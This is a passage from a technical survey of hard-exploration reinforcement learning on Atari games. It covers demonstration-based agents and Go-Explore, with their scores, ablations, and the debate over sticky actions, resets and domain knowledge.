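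DQfD scored 4,740 on Montezuma's Revenge and 51 on Pitfall. The best earlier result that Hester and colleagues list for Montezuma's Revenge is 3,706, from an agent with an exploration bonus and no demonstrations. The improvement was modest even though the demonstrations had removed the need to find the rewards by chance.

A year later, *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018), from another DeepMind team, showed how much of the remaining difficulty lay in the learning algorithm. It introduced Ape-X DQfD, which combines demonstrations with 128 copies of the agent playing in parallel. The team also raised the discount factor, which sets how much the agent values distant rewards, from the usual 0.99 to 0.999. Rewards in Montezuma's Revenge can be several hundred steps apart, and a reward 500 steps away keeps less than 1% of its value at 0.99 (0.99⁵⁰⁰) but about 61% at 0.999.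 Earlier agents became unstable at such high discount factors, so the team added a term to the training objective that discourages each update from changing the value estimates for the next state.

Ape-X DQfD averaged 29,384 on Montezuma's Revenge with no-op starts. It learned from five recordings of human play, which scored between 32,300 and 34,900 and appear to be the same ones DQfD used. If so, the sixfold improvement over DQfD came from better learning and more computation, not more human help. OpenAI had concluded from the backward algorithm that exploration was the harder part of games like this one, but the improvement suggests that an agent still has a lot to learn after it has been shown the rewards.

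The demonstrations were still necessary. When Pohlen and colleagues removed them, performance collapsed on the games with sparse rewards. Even with demonstrations, the agent scored only 3,997 on Pitfall, compared with 6,464 for an average human and 47,821 for the best recording.

### Learning from YouTube videos

DQfD needs recordings made inside the emulator because they must show which button the player pressed. *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube* (Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues, 2018) used ordinary videos of people playing, with no record of button presses or rewards. These videos differed from the emulator's picture in colour, size and shape, and sometimes had text or other additions on the screen.

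To compare such different pictures, they first trained a network to turn each frame into a list of numbers. It learned from three videos per game by predicting the time between two frames, and between a frame and a snippet of the soundtrack. These tasks encourage the network to encode things that change as the game proceeds, such as the player's position or the keys collected. Frames from different videos that show the same situation therefore end up with similar lists.

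The program then placed a checkpoint at every sixteenth frame of one video, or about once per second of play. The agent received a reward of 0.5 whenever its screen came close enough to one of the next two checkpoints. The agent had to work out the joystick moves for itself, but the rewards were no longer sparse, because the video marked the route in small steps.

With these rewards added to the game's own, the best agent averaged 58,175 on Montezuma's Revenge and 76,813 on Pitfall. With the checkpoint rewards alone, without the game's score, it still reached 37,233 and 54,912. The same learning algorithm without a video found no rewards in either game. Aytar and colleagues also tried restarting the agent from saved moments along its route, as Hosu and Rebedea had done, but this added very little. This makes sense, because an agent that gets a reward every second or so has little need of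 a shortcut to the next one.

These are the scores of the five methods, which were not all tested in the same way. The three DeepMind agents were tested from no-op starts, human checkpoint replay began from human-made starting points, and the backward algorithm's figure is a high score, not an average over many games.

| Method | What people supplied | What the agent no longer had to do | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
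|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human checkpoint replay | 100 saved states | Travel to distant rooms | 379 | not tested |
| DQfD | A few games with actions and rewards | Find the first rewards by chance | 4,740 | 51 |
| Ape-X DQfD | Five games with actions and rewards | Find the first rewards by chance | 29,384 | 3,997 |
| YouTube checkpoints | Videos only | Go long periods without reward | 58,175 | 76,813 |
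| Backward algorithm | One game with saved states | Discover more than a short stretch at a time | 74,500 | failed |

### When every game starts differently

All of these methods benefit because the rooms, keys and monsters of an Atari game are always in the same places, so a route that worked in the recording will work again with small changes in timing. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2019) removed this advantage. It introduced eight tasks in a three-dimensional world that the agent sees in first person, and varied the starting position and features such as the colours, shapes and places of objects between episodes.

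In the Baseball task, the agent has to find a stick, knock a ball off a tall stand, pick up the ball and touch a sensor with it. This opens a door to a room with an apple, which provides the only reward. Three people recorded a total of 100 demonstrations for each task.

The new agent, R2D3, learned six of the eight tasks and matched or beat the average human demonstrator on four. An agent trained only to predict the human's actions learned none, so copying alone was not enough. DQfD, which has no memory of earlier screens, also failed on all eight. R2D3 without the demonstrations never received any reward and failed on all eight too.

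R2D3 seems to use the demonstrations as hints about what to try. Early in training on Baseball, before it had earned any reward, it was already picking up and raising the stick, while the version without demonstrations rarely touched the stick. On most of the tasks it learned, R2D3 did best when only one in 256 training sequences came from a person, whereas Ape-X DQfD had used one in four. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that a larger share might make the agent fit the demonstrations too closely and generalise less well.

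In one task, the demonstrators stacked two blocks so that one stayed in contact with a sensor, but R2D3 found a bug that kept the sensor active without the stack. After the researchers fixed the bug, R2D3 learned to stack the blocks.

R2D3 is good evidence that demonstrations can help an agent learn something more flexible than a route. But each task took at least 10 billion steps of practice, and the flexibility did not extend to new tasks, so each of the eight needed its own recordings. The quality of the recordings also mattered. For one of the two tasks the agent had failed, only 54% of the original recordings showed a success, and once the researchers added 30 more, the agent solved it in every training run.

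### Whether a demonstration defeats the purpose

Montezuma's Revenge became a famous test because agents couldn't find its rewards, and a demonstration shows them where the rewards are. OpenAI acknowledged that starting from recorded states meant exploration could "largely be bypassed", and Hester and colleagues described demonstrations as usable "in place of smarter exploration". Hosu and Rebedea expected critics to call their saved states a "deus ex-machina", and replied that human players also bring outside help to the game, namely common sense about ladders and keys. That is a reasonable point about comparisons with people, but unlike common sense, a recording of Montezuma's Revenge helps only in that game.

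When OpenAI later announced RND in *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards*, it stressed that the method used no human demonstrations. RND's average score was about a ninth of the backward algorithm's high score, but only RND's result was about exploration.

The case for demonstrations is that most practical problems don't test exploration. Hester and colleagues cite data centres, self-driving vehicles and recommendation systems as examples. Engineers in these fields often have records of a person or an older program doing the job adequately, but no accurate simulator in which a new agent could fail millions of times. An agent that ignored the records would learn more slowly and do more damage in the process. In its first million steps, DQfD outperformed a comparable agent without demonstrations on 41 of 42 Atari games, and that agent needed 83 million steps on average to catch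 up.

This argument works well for DQfD but less well for the backward algorithm, which must restore saved states thousands of times. A company can't return a real vehicle to its state ten seconds before a crash. Salimans and Chen acknowledge that imitation methods need less control over the environment, so their method suits problems with a good simulator, such as some in robotics.

Some of the learning methods worked across many games. Using the same settings throughout, a version of Ape-X DQfD with a larger network beat the average human on 40 of 42 games and the best recording on 34. That is much broader evidence than a high score on one game, and providing five recordings per game takes an engineer little effort. But the result is evidence about learning from examples, and provides little evidence about how the same agent would do in an unfamiliar game without human demonstrations.

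## Go-Explore: saving game states and returning to them

The backward algorithm needs a recording of successful play, but a person doesn't have to make it. In January 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues, then at Uber AI Labs, published Go-Explore, an algorithm that finds its own route through a game and then trains a neural network on what it found. The phase that finds the route uses no neural network and presses buttons at random. It gets much further than ordinary random play because it keeps an archive of saved game states, so it can immediately return to any of them and continue from there.

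### The algorithm

The archive sorts game states into cells, which are groups of similar states that the program treats as one place. For each cell it holds one saved emulator state, the list of actions that led there from the start of the game, the score on arrival and the length of the route. The whole procedure has seven steps:

1. Start an archive that contains only the opening state of the game.
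2. Pick a cell from the archive at random, with better odds for cells that look promising.
3. Restore the emulator state saved for that cell.
4. Take 100 random actions, each lasting four frames. Each time, repeat the previous action with a probability of 95% and otherwise draw a new one. Stop early if the game ends.
5. Add every new cell visited on the way to the archive. If a cell is already there, replace its entry when the new route has a higher score, or the same score in fewer actions.
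6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the search has used up its budget of frames, which takes millions of rounds.
7. Take the best routes from several searches and train a neural network on them with the backward algorithm, while no-op starts and sticky actions make the game unpredictable. This is the robustification phase.

The program has a 95% chance of repeating its previous action, so it holds the same button for 20 actions on average, or about 1.3 seconds of play, and makes only about six separate choices per round. That is often enough to cross part of a room or climb a ladder. If it picked a new random action every time, it would mostly jitter on the spot.

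The program climbs each ladder by chance and saves the result, without learning how to climb ladders in general, so each lucky stretch has to happen only once. As in the backward algorithm, the difficulties along a long route add up instead of multiplying, but Go-Explore doesn't need anyone to find the route first. Ecoffet and colleagues compare an agent with an exploration bonus to someone searching a dark house with a flashlight, and Go-Explore to someone switching on the lights room by room. They designed the archive to prevent detachment, and the direct return to a saved state to prevent derailment.

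The search produces a memorised list of button presses, much like the Brute's, and sticky actions would break it in the same way. The main difference is that the Brute could not detect when two branches reached the same spot, whereas Go-Explore assigns both to one cell and keeps the better route.

Robustification has to turn this list into a player that reacts to the screen. Ecoffet and colleagues found the backward algorithm unreliable when it learned from a single demonstration. Only 40% of their attempts succeeded with routes that finished the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. The program could make as many demonstrations as they wanted, so they changed the algorithm to learn from ten at once, choosing one at random for each practice game. All five attempts with the changed algorithm succeeded.

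### Plain and informed cells

The definition of a cell determines what the program treats as a new place. Cells that are too narrow fill the archive with near-duplicates, while cells that are too broad make the program merge places it should explore separately and keep only one. Ecoffet and colleagues tried two designs.

The plain cell is a crude copy of the screen. The program turns the picture grey, shrinks it to 11 by 8 pixels and reduces the brightness to 8 levels. Two screens belong to the same cell if all 88 pixels then match, so a skull that moves by one pixel on the original screen usually doesn't change the cell. Nothing in this procedure refers to a particular game, but the researchers chose the picture size and the number of grey levels by grid search, trying many combinations on Montezuma's Revenge and keeping the one that worked best.

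The informed cell describes the situation in the game. For Montezuma's Revenge, it consists of the character's position on a coarse grid, the room, the level, and the rooms in which the character found the keys it is holding. For Pitfall, it is just the position and the room. The researchers wrote small classifiers by hand to read these facts from the screen:

- To find the character, the code looks for pixels with a red value of 228, which happens to work in both games.
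- If the character jumps from the far right of the screen to the far left, the code concludes that it has entered the next room to the right.
- In Pitfall, the code also has to allow for underground passages, which skip three rooms at a time, and for a map whose two ends join.
- In Montezuma's Revenge, the code raises the level number when the character leaves the treasure room, the last room of each level, and recognises keys by their picture in the inventory.

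Tracking rooms also affected when episodes ended. When the character in Montezuma's Revenge loses a life, it reappears where it entered the room, and the code could wrongly record this as a change of room. The researchers therefore ended each episode at the first lost life. In Pitfall they let play continue after a lost life, partly because dying there can move the character past hazards to the other side of the screen.

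Only the search used the cells defined with domain knowledge. The network trained in the second phase took only the screen as input, so it did not depend on the hand-written code while it played.

The two versions also chose cells differently. With plain cells on Montezuma's Revenge, the program favoured cells it had rarely used:

weight = 1 + 0.1 / √(times chosen + 0.001) + 0.3 / √(times seen + 0.001)

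A cell's chance of being picked is proportional to its weight. A cell that the program has seen once and never chosen has a weight of about 4.5, and the weight of a heavily used cell is close to 1. With informed cells, a separate grid search ended up giving the visit counts no influence at all, and the rule became

weight = 0.1^(levels behind the furthest level reached) × (1 + 0.3 × missing neighbours to the side + 0.1 × missing neighbours above or below + 10 if the archive has no cell at the same spot with more keys)

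A cell on the newest level with no neighbours to the side and no version of itself with more keys has a weight of 1 + 0.6 + 10 = 11.6. A cell one level back that has all of these has a weight of 0.1, so the program is 116 times as likely to continue from the first cell. The rule directs the search towards keys and later levels, which is how a person wins the game, so it goes well beyond describing the screen compactly.

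### The scores with each kind of cell

An experiment that removes part of a system to see how much the result depended on it is called an ablation. Comparing the two versions gives an ablation of the domain knowledge:

| Game and cells | Rooms found in the search | Average best score in the search | Average score after robustification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, plain | 35 | 57,439 | 43,763 |
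| Montezuma's Revenge, informed | 238 | 148,220 | 666,474 |
| Pitfall, plain | 22 | no reward | not attempted |
| Pitfall, informed | 255 | 70,264 | 59,494 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, 57 of the 100 searches with plain cells finished the first level within 1.2 billion frames, and one also finished the second. All 50 searches with informed cells finished at least seven levels within 600 million frames. They took 58 million frames on average to finish the first level, while the plain searches that finished it took 640 million.

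The plain version still scored 43,763 points, almost four times the best earlier average without demonstrations (11,540) and more than the human expert's 34,900. Although the search had been deterministic, the networks were tested with both sticky actions and no-op starts, and they finished the first level in 99.8% of test games.

On Pitfall, the plain search found most of its cells in the first 500 million frames and then almost stopped finding new ones, probably because it was assigning similar-looking rooms to the same cells. When Ecoffet and colleagues used 16 grey levels instead of 8, the search kept finding new cells and reached up to 30 rooms, but it ran out of memory at 50 gigabytes before finding any treasure.

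The informed search visited all 255 rooms of Pitfall, but similar rooms caused trouble in the second phase because the network didn't receive the room number. A route may require it to run left in one room and right in an identical one. All five attempts to train a network on a full-length route failed. Training succeeded after the researchers cut the routes to half their length, which left demonstrations worth about 35,800 points. On average, the trained networks outscored the best of their demonstrations, so they probably learned to handle parts of the game that the shortened routes didn't cover. The best single game reached 107,363 of a possible 112,000 points.

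This training needed some adjustments for Pitfall. Atari researchers commonly clip every reward to between −1 and 1 so that the same settings can work across games. In Pitfall, clipping would make a one-point penalty count as much as a treasure worth thousands, so Ecoffet and colleagues multiplied the rewards by 0.001 instead. They also let the agent fall up to 250 points behind the demonstration before ending an attempt, a limit they found by trial and error on this game.

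The searches needed little hardware. Each ran on one machine with 22 processor cores. On Montezuma's Revenge, a search took about 27 hours with plain cells and 75 hours with cells that used domain knowledge. On Pitfall, it took nearly eight days. Robustification on Montezuma's Revenge took longer than a search that finished the first level. Each robustification run used 16 graphics processors for two and a half days, or four and a half days for Pitfall, and required between 4 and 8 billion frames.

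Producing a finished player takes more frames than a single search, because each network learned from several successful searches, ten on Montezuma's Revenge and four on Pitfall. At a success rate of 57%, ten successes take about 18 plain searches, or 21 billion frames if each runs to the end. Ten informed searches on Montezuma's Revenge used 6 billion frames. RND trained for about 2 billion frames in total.

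### What the saved states contributed

In a deterministic game, the program could also return to a cell by replaying the stored actions from the start. The search would find the same things, only more slowly. Ecoffet and colleagues say that restoring states reduced the number of frames at least tenfold, and their detailed figures show much larger savings:

| Stage of the search | Frames with saved states | Frames with replay |
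|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, informed, end of level 1 | 58 million | 1.5 billion |
| Montezuma's Revenge, plain, end of level 1 | 640 million | 33 billion |
| Montezuma's Revenge, informed, end of level 3 | 173 million | 12 billion |
| Pitfall, informed, whole search | 4 billion | 1,060 billion |

The saving ranges from about 26-fold to 265-fold and grows as the search moves further from the start, because each trip back gets longer. The original announcement, *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018), reported that saved states made the first level 45 times faster to solve. The Pitfall experiment was practical only with resets to saved states, not with replay.

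Access to the emulator alone is not enough, however. Planning algorithms also try out moves in a copy of the game before committing to one. The best known, UCT, scores zero on both games, and another, Fractal Monte Carlo, scores 5,600 on Montezuma's Revenge. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, a major reason is that these planners start a new search after every move and keep no record of where they have been. This suggests that the archive matters as well as the resets, although the planners also differ from Go-Explore in other ways.

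The 2019 ablation doesn't show how much the resets contributed, because both versions used them. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2023) compares other learners with and without resets. Its method starts some training episodes from a previously visited state whose estimated value is especially uncertain, and the rest from the normal beginning. The learner is otherwise unchanged, and it can't use resets during testing. On Deep Sea, a small problem designed to test exploration, many agents earned no reward without resets but solved the task easily with them. On Montezuma's Revenge, resets allowed a fairly simple descendant of DQN to exceed the human score.

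So resets can help a great deal without code that reads the room number. Yin and colleagues point out that Go-Explore chooses where to return using heuristics tailored to these games, whereas their rule works with any measure of uncertainty.

*The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also presents Go-Explore as evidence for the value of resets, since agents without them had not matched its scores on Montezuma's Revenge. But Go-Explore's highest scores also depended on cells defined using domain knowledge, so the difference in scores doesn't show how much resets alone can achieve.

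### The treasure-room bug

A player who reaches the treasure room of Montezuma's Revenge can collect gems worth 1,000 points each for a short time before the game moves on to the next level. Go-Explore found a sequence of actions that prevents this, so the gems keep appearing and the score can rise for as long as the character stays in the room.

Players call this the treasure room curse. According to Atari Compendium's tips page for *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player triggers it by pushing against the right side of the room until the music stops. The character can then collect enough treasure to take the score counter past a million, but can never leave the room.

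A search that keeps the highest-scoring route to each cell tends to favour routes that use a bug like this. Of the 57 plain searches that finished the first level, 51 had a best-scoring route that used the bug. Ecoffet and colleagues removed these routes before robustification, so the 43,763 points do not come from the bug. The search phase's average of 57,439 does appear to include points from it, which makes the plain search look closer to the informed one than it was.

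To remove routes affected by the curse, the researchers kept only those that had reached the highest level in the archive, since a character under the curse can't advance. This correction was fair and probably lowered the reported score, but it required the level number, which Ecoffet and colleagues class as domain knowledge. So the version described as having no domain knowledge used a little when people selected the demonstrations.

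The informed searches didn't need the filter. Their rule for choosing cells gave much higher priority to cells in the newest level, so they spent less time in old treasure rooms, and none of their best routes used the bug. The extra knowledge made the search faster and kept it closer to what the researchers wanted, which the score alone did not fully measure.

### The busy-highway problem

Searching a deterministic copy of the game can also lead to a route that no player could follow reliably. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to cross a busy highway. It can walk straight through the traffic, which is never safe, or detour over a bridge, which always works.

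Suppose the highway has six lanes and even a perfect player has only a 50% chance of surviving each one, because nobody can predict the cars. A player who tries to cross succeeds once in 64 attempts on average. Go-Explore's search saves its state after each lane and can restore it with the same cars in the same places, so it needs only about two attempts per lane, or twelve in all, to find a route across.

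The route through the traffic and the route over the bridge end in the same cell with the same score, so the archive keeps only the shorter one, through the traffic. Robustification then trains only on demonstrations that got through the traffic by luck, and no amount of this training can produce a reliable player.

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest giving robustification many more routes from the search, hoping that some use the bridge. In their follow-up paper, they add that the program could repeat the search with different random events and estimate which routes work consistently. A third option is to return to cells with a trained policy instead of a saved state. The agent would then have to survive the traffic again on every trip, so it would be far more likely to settle on the bridge.

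Ecoffet and colleagues report that the problem was not a major obstacle in their experiments. This is unsurprising for Atari games, which were designed for people with imperfect timing, so a good player can usually recover from a late button press. The result is less reassuring for robots, the application they emphasise most, because a real environment can differ from the simulator in ways the robot can neither predict nor correct.

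### Where the score came from

On Montezuma's Revenge, the informed version scored 15 times as much as the plain one. This ratio was smaller after the search and grew during robustification because all levels after the third are nearly identical. Ecoffet and colleagues trained the informed networks on routes that stopped at the end of the third level and were worth between 35,200 and 51,900 points. The networks then continued through the repeated levels and completed 49.7 levels on average.

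Many of the networks were still alive when the test ended at 400,000 frames, so their average score of 666,474 partly reflects the time limit. Without the limit, the best network played for the equivalent of 28.7 hours, completed 1,441 levels and scored 18,003,200 points, compared with the human record of 1,219,200.

Nearly all the plain demonstrations came from searches that had finished only the first level, so their networks had no examples of the levels that repeat. The human recording that Salimans and Chen used scored higher than any of the informed demonstrations, but it had the same limitation because it didn't finish the third level. The hand-written code seems to have mattered mainly because it let the search reach the repeating part of the game.

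The ablation does not show which part of the domain knowledge was responsible, because the informed version had different cells, a different rule for choosing among them and its own tuned settings. In the follow-up, Ecoffet and colleagues report that considering neighbouring cells greatly improved the results on Montezuma's Revenge but had little effect on Pitfall. Better cells therefore don't account for all of the difference on Montezuma's Revenge.

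On Pitfall, the informed cells included the room number, which the code worked out by tracking every change of room since the start. The plain cells could not include this information. In effect, the researchers had given the search a memory as well as a better description of the screen. An ablation that gave the plain version some general-purpose memory would have separated the effects of the two, but they left that for later work.

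The complete failure of plain cells on Pitfall also makes the method look more dependent on game-specific code than it is, because the cells had been tuned for Montezuma's Revenge. In the follow-up, the program adjusted the picture size and grey levels automatically during the search, and the plain version averaged 6,954 points on Pitfall, slightly more than an average human. Game-specific code still helped greatly: the informed version in the same study averaged 102,571 points, nearly 15 times as many.

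In *Cell-Free Latent Go-Explore*, Gallouédec and Dellandréa (2022) warn that Go-Explore can fail completely when its hand-designed cells are not informative enough. As a general replacement, they use a description of the state that a neural network learns. They report better exploration than leading methods on several hard problems, including Montezuma's Revenge.

Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling (2023), in *Time-Myopic Go-Explore*, suspect that poor cells kept 43 of the 100 plain searches from finishing the first level. When two different situations shrink to the same small picture, the archive has to drop one of them, and everything beyond it may become unreachable. They trained a network to estimate how many steps separate two screens, and added a state to the archive only if it was far enough in time from every state already there. Their program never overwrites an entry, so it can't lose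 a place in this way. But their test runs lasted only 5 million frames, less than 1% of the length of the original searches, so they are evidence only about the early part of the game, not about whether learned cells could take a search through all three levels.

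## The dispute over whether Go-Explore solved the game

Uber AI Labs announced Go-Explore in a blog post on 26 November 2018, two months before the paper appeared, and called Montezuma's Revenge "solved" in the title. Lehman and colleagues reported that networks trained on routes found with informed cells averaged 469,209 points, and that some passed two million. With plain cells, the average was 35,410. RND, the exploration-bonus method, held the previous record, with an average of 11,347 and a best game of 17,500. Lehman and colleagues described the advance as two orders of magnitude. That fits the best games, but Go-Explore's average was about 41 times RND's with informed cells and only about 3 times with plain ones.

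The scores also came from different tests. Go-Explore's networks were tested only with no-op starts, whereas RND was run with sticky actions throughout. Other researchers soon objected to this online, and several of Go-Explore's developers replied.

### The first scores with sticky actions

In a note added to the post on 3 December, Lehman and colleagues explained that no-op starts had been the usual test since at least 2015, and that they had not known the field was moving away from them. That shift was far from complete, but tests of RND, their main comparison, no longer used no-op starts. *Dopamine* (2018), published that December, describes a software framework for reinforcement learning experiments that uses sticky actions by default.

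The developers first ran their existing networks with sticky actions. They then trained new ones with sticky actions switched on during robustification, and published those results on 12 December. These are the average scores, with the ones from the January 2019 paper for comparison:

| Networks and test | Montezuma's Revenge, plain cells | Montezuma's Revenge, informed cells | Pitfall, informed cells |
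|---|---|---|---|
| Original networks, no-op starts | 35,410 | 469,209 | over 21,000 |
| Original networks, sticky actions | 19,540 | 72,543 | 4,655 |
| Retrained networks, sticky actions | 33,836 | 281,264 | 20,527 |
| January 2019 paper, sticky actions | 43,763 | 666,474 | 59,494 |

(The 3 December note has 19,540 and 72,543 the other way round, evidently by mistake. Joost Huizinga, one of the developers, gave 19,540 at the time as the score without domain knowledge.)

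The critics were right that the test mattered. With sticky actions, the original informed networks lost 85% of their score on Montezuma's Revenge and the plain ones lost 45%. But these networks still beat RND's average, and the developers largely dealt with the complaint in just over two weeks by retraining, which brought the plain version back to within 5% of its original score.

### Determinism and resets during training

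Retraining could not resolve a more serious objection about the search phase, where Go-Explore finds its rewards. During that phase, Go-Explore faced no randomness and could jump back to any saved state. RND played with sticky actions on, started every game in the first room, and had to get past the same monsters each time. Critics asked whether Go-Explore could have found its routes under those conditions.

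Some critics concluded that Go-Explore was not a reinforcement learning method at all, but a planner followed by a network that learns to imitate the result. The developers replied that the planners tested in the original benchmark paper had all scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, but later planners had done better. One critic described a planner from a 2016 undergraduate thesis that reached 14,900 points, more than RND's average, with the help of a few rules written for the game. These rules kept it from exploring the same position in the same room twice and penalized it for opening certain doors, because it had been wasting keys. An earlier planner without such rules had scored 540. This suggests that other researchers could have raised their scores by planning with the emulator, and that few had tried because they didn't think that was the purpose of the benchmark.

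Huizinga defended the comparison with RND on different grounds, arguing that a method that works in an unpredictable game can also run in a predictable one, so RND's score was a fair record to beat under either set of rules. That is a good argument that nobody had scored higher, but it doesn't show that Go-Explore explores better than RND, because the game would have been easier for RND under Go-Explore's rules and nobody had designed RND to take advantage of them.

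Other readers thought the resets were harmless. They argued that if a network can learn to travel to any chosen state, restoring a saved state only saves time. The sceptics doubted that a network could learn this. The states worth returning to are new ones, which the program may have reached only once, and a network usually needs many examples before it can do anything reliably. They thought it was up to Uber to show that it could be done.

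### The case for two benchmarks

The developers, Lehman and colleagues, mainly replied that the field had confused two problems, one in which only the finished player must handle randomness and one in which the learning algorithm must also handle it during training. They argued that when engineers have a simulator they can make deterministic, only the finished player matters, not how it found its solution. They expected most applications to fit this case for the foreseeable future, since reinforcement learning needs enormous amounts of practice and may take unsafe actions during training. But when a robot has to learn in the real world, the algorithm can't avoid randomness, so they proposed a benchmark for each case. They claimed the record on the benchmark with randomness only in testing, and acknowledged that RND held the record on the one with randomness in both training and testing.

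This is a sensible way to sort applications, but the question was less open for Atari than the Go-Explore team suggested. They believed that few people had considered it before, yet Machado and colleagues had proposed sticky actions in 2017 as a standard for both training and evaluation. In their own experiments, Machado and colleagues scored agents on the last 100 games played during training, so they had no separate test to which the randomness could be confined. However, their main worry was about programs that memorise a sequence of moves, and Go-Explore's finished networks do pass the test they designed to catch those.

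Simulators that meet Go-Explore's conditions are common. Yin and colleagues point out that some simulators are the task itself, as in chess, Go and video games, while others are simplified models of a real task, such as moving a robot arm, driving a car or controlling the plasma in a fusion reactor. Most can save and restore their state. They can usually be deterministic too, because a computer generates its "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers.

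A robot or a car, however, must also work outside the simulator. Adrien Ecoffet, another of the developers, acknowledges this in an interview with Amer, in *Machine Learning Pwns Old-School Atari Games*, and says that imitation learning can make a solution reliable despite slight differences between the simulation and the world. The experiments used only a simulated robot arm, so they tested whether its policy could handle variation inside the simulator, not whether it would work on a physical arm. The introduction to the interview nevertheless credits Go-Explore with helping robots explore real-world environments.

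The announcement also said that the deterministic environments Go-Explore could use included learned world models, which are networks trained to predict what a game will do next. In 2017, these were not good enough for Atari. Machado and colleagues show one early model of Freeway that made major errors after 30 steps and had lost some of the cars by step 120. The best model they discuss seemed accurate for up to 100 steps, far fewer than a route through a level of Montezuma's Revenge takes.

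For some tasks, a deterministic copy would also teach the wrong lesson. One critic gave the example of poker. With a fixed seed, the same cards come up every time, so a search would learn which hands win instead of how to play. Huizinga agreed that poker was a poor fit for Go-Explore.

A bigger gap in the proposal is that it separates benchmarks only by randomness and ignores resets, which Go-Explore's search also had. A simulator can have both randomness and resets, because it can restore a saved state and then let random events unfold differently. Resets still help in this case. To judge an action, a learner needs to know its average result, but in a large random environment it may see each situation only once. Resets let it return to the situation and repeat the action many times, so it can measure the average directly. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* uses this idea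 to prove that an algorithm with resets can learn efficiently under much weaker assumptions than existing algorithms need without them.

This supports the developers' view that training with a resettable simulator deserves to be studied as a separate problem. Both the proof and the experiments by Yin and colleagues treat it that way, allowing resets in training but not when the finished player is in use. The evidence also supports the critics, because if resets make a problem easier to learn, a chart that mixes agents with and without them compares results on different problems. Bellemare and colleagues built resets into the Atari benchmark from the start so that researchers could study planning and learning with a model. Go-Explore's use of them was therefore legitimate, but RND belonged to a line of research that did not use them.

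### The shrunken screen

Critics also attacked the version that was supposed to have no domain knowledge. One critic called its cells, which are shrunken copies of the screen, a domain-specific hack. In Montezuma's Revenge, most of what changes on the screen is the character moving, so a shrunken copy roughly records the character's position. The critic doubted that the method would work in a three-dimensional game, where the whole view changes whenever the player turns.

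Huizinga agreed that the method would probably do poorly there. He said it used no domain knowledge in the sense that it could run on any Atari game, though it wouldn't work well on all of them. He added that its success on Montezuma's Revenge had surprised the developers too. His description is fair, but it omits the grid search on Montezuma's Revenge that had set the picture size and the number of grey levels.

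*First return, then explore*, which came out as a preprint in 2020 and in *Nature* in 2021, replaced these fixed settings with an automatic procedure. During the search, Ecoffet and colleagues had the program keep a sample of up to 10,000 recent screens. At regular intervals it tried out different widths, heights and numbers of grey levels, checked how each would sort the sample into cells, and kept the settings with the best score:

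score = evenness / √(|n/T − 1| + 1)

Here n is the number of cells that the settings produce, and T is the target number, a fixed fraction of the sample size. Evenness is 1 if every cell holds the same number of screens and falls towards 0 if most screens land in a few cells. If the target is 1,000 cells and the screens are spread evenly, settings that produce 1,000 cells score 1, while settings that produce 4,000 score 1/√4, or 0.5. The formula penalizes settings that treat every screen as a new place or lump different places together.

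The new procedure scored 43,791 on Montezuma's Revenge, almost exactly what the hand-tuned cells had scored in 2019, so the plain version's result on that game no longer depended on tuning on it. The criticism about three-dimensional worlds still applied. For the robot arm, Ecoffet and colleagues wrote a description of the situation by hand, using information from inside the simulator, instead of using shrunken pictures.

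### Eleven games

The same program was then tested on eleven games that were known for hard exploration or on which earlier agents had not reached the average human level. These are the average scores of the finished networks, which played from the screen with sticky actions. The figures here and below are from the 2020 preprint.

| Game | Best earlier agent | Go-Explore, plain cells | Average human |
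|---|---|---|---|
| Berzerk | 1,383 | 197,376 | 2,630 |
| Bowling | 69 | 260 | 160 |
| Centipede | 10,166 | 1,422,628 | 12,017 |
| Freeway | 34 | 34 | 30 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 7,588 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 11,618 | 43,791 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 6,954 | 6,463 |
| Private Eye | 26,364 | 95,756 | 69,571 |
| Skiing | −10,386 | −3,660 | −4,336 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 19,671 | 12,326 |
| Venture | 1,916 | 2,281 | 1,187 |

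Go-Explore beat the average human on all eleven games. It also beat the best earlier agent on ten and tied it on Freeway, where both reached the maximum score. These results are the best answer to the charge that the method was made for one game. The exploration bonuses that worked on Montezuma's Revenge gave no clear advantage on most other hard games, whereas Go-Explore helped on nearly all of them without game-specific code. However, it still used resets and a deterministic search, which the earlier agents in the table did not have.

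When choosing those earlier agents, Ecoffet and colleagues left out any result tested only with no-op starts, a method they now called deprecated. That rule would have excluded the scores in their own 2018 announcement. It also let them discount Agent57, which DeepMind had just similarly claimed beat the average human on every game.

A second result needs more caution. The search phase found routes that beat the average human on all 55 games Ecoffet and colleagues tried, and outscored the best earlier agents on 46 of them (83.6%). NVIDIA's *Retracing AI's Steps*, a summary of the *Nature* version, gives 85.5%, or 47 games, so the count seems to have risen by one between versions. On 44 of the 55 games, the researchers never trained a network, because of the cost. The scores on those games come from memorised lists of button presses in a deterministic game, while the agents they were compared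 with had to react to sticky actions. The Brute, which only memorised, had once beaten the best learning method on 45 of 55 games. Ecoffet and colleagues make clear that these are scores for routes, but NVIDIA reports only that Go-Explore beat the best algorithms 85.5% of the time.

### Go-Explore without resets

The sceptics of 2018 had asked for a network that could travel to a chosen place by itself, and the 2020 work includes one. In this policy-based version, the game has sticky actions from the start of training and the program never restores a saved state. The archive still records the best route to every cell, but as a list of cells to pass through:

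1. The program picks a cell from the archive and looks up the route to it.
2. The network receives the screen and the next cell on the route, and tries to get there. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching that cell or one of the nine after it, and 3 for the last cell on the route.
3. Once it arrives, it explores. Half the time it acts at random, and otherwise it pursues new goals, such as a neighbouring cell that is not in the archive yet.
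4. The program adds any new cells to the archive and trains the network on what happened. Some copies of the agent also replay successful routes, so that the network can learn from a success that has happened only once or a few times.

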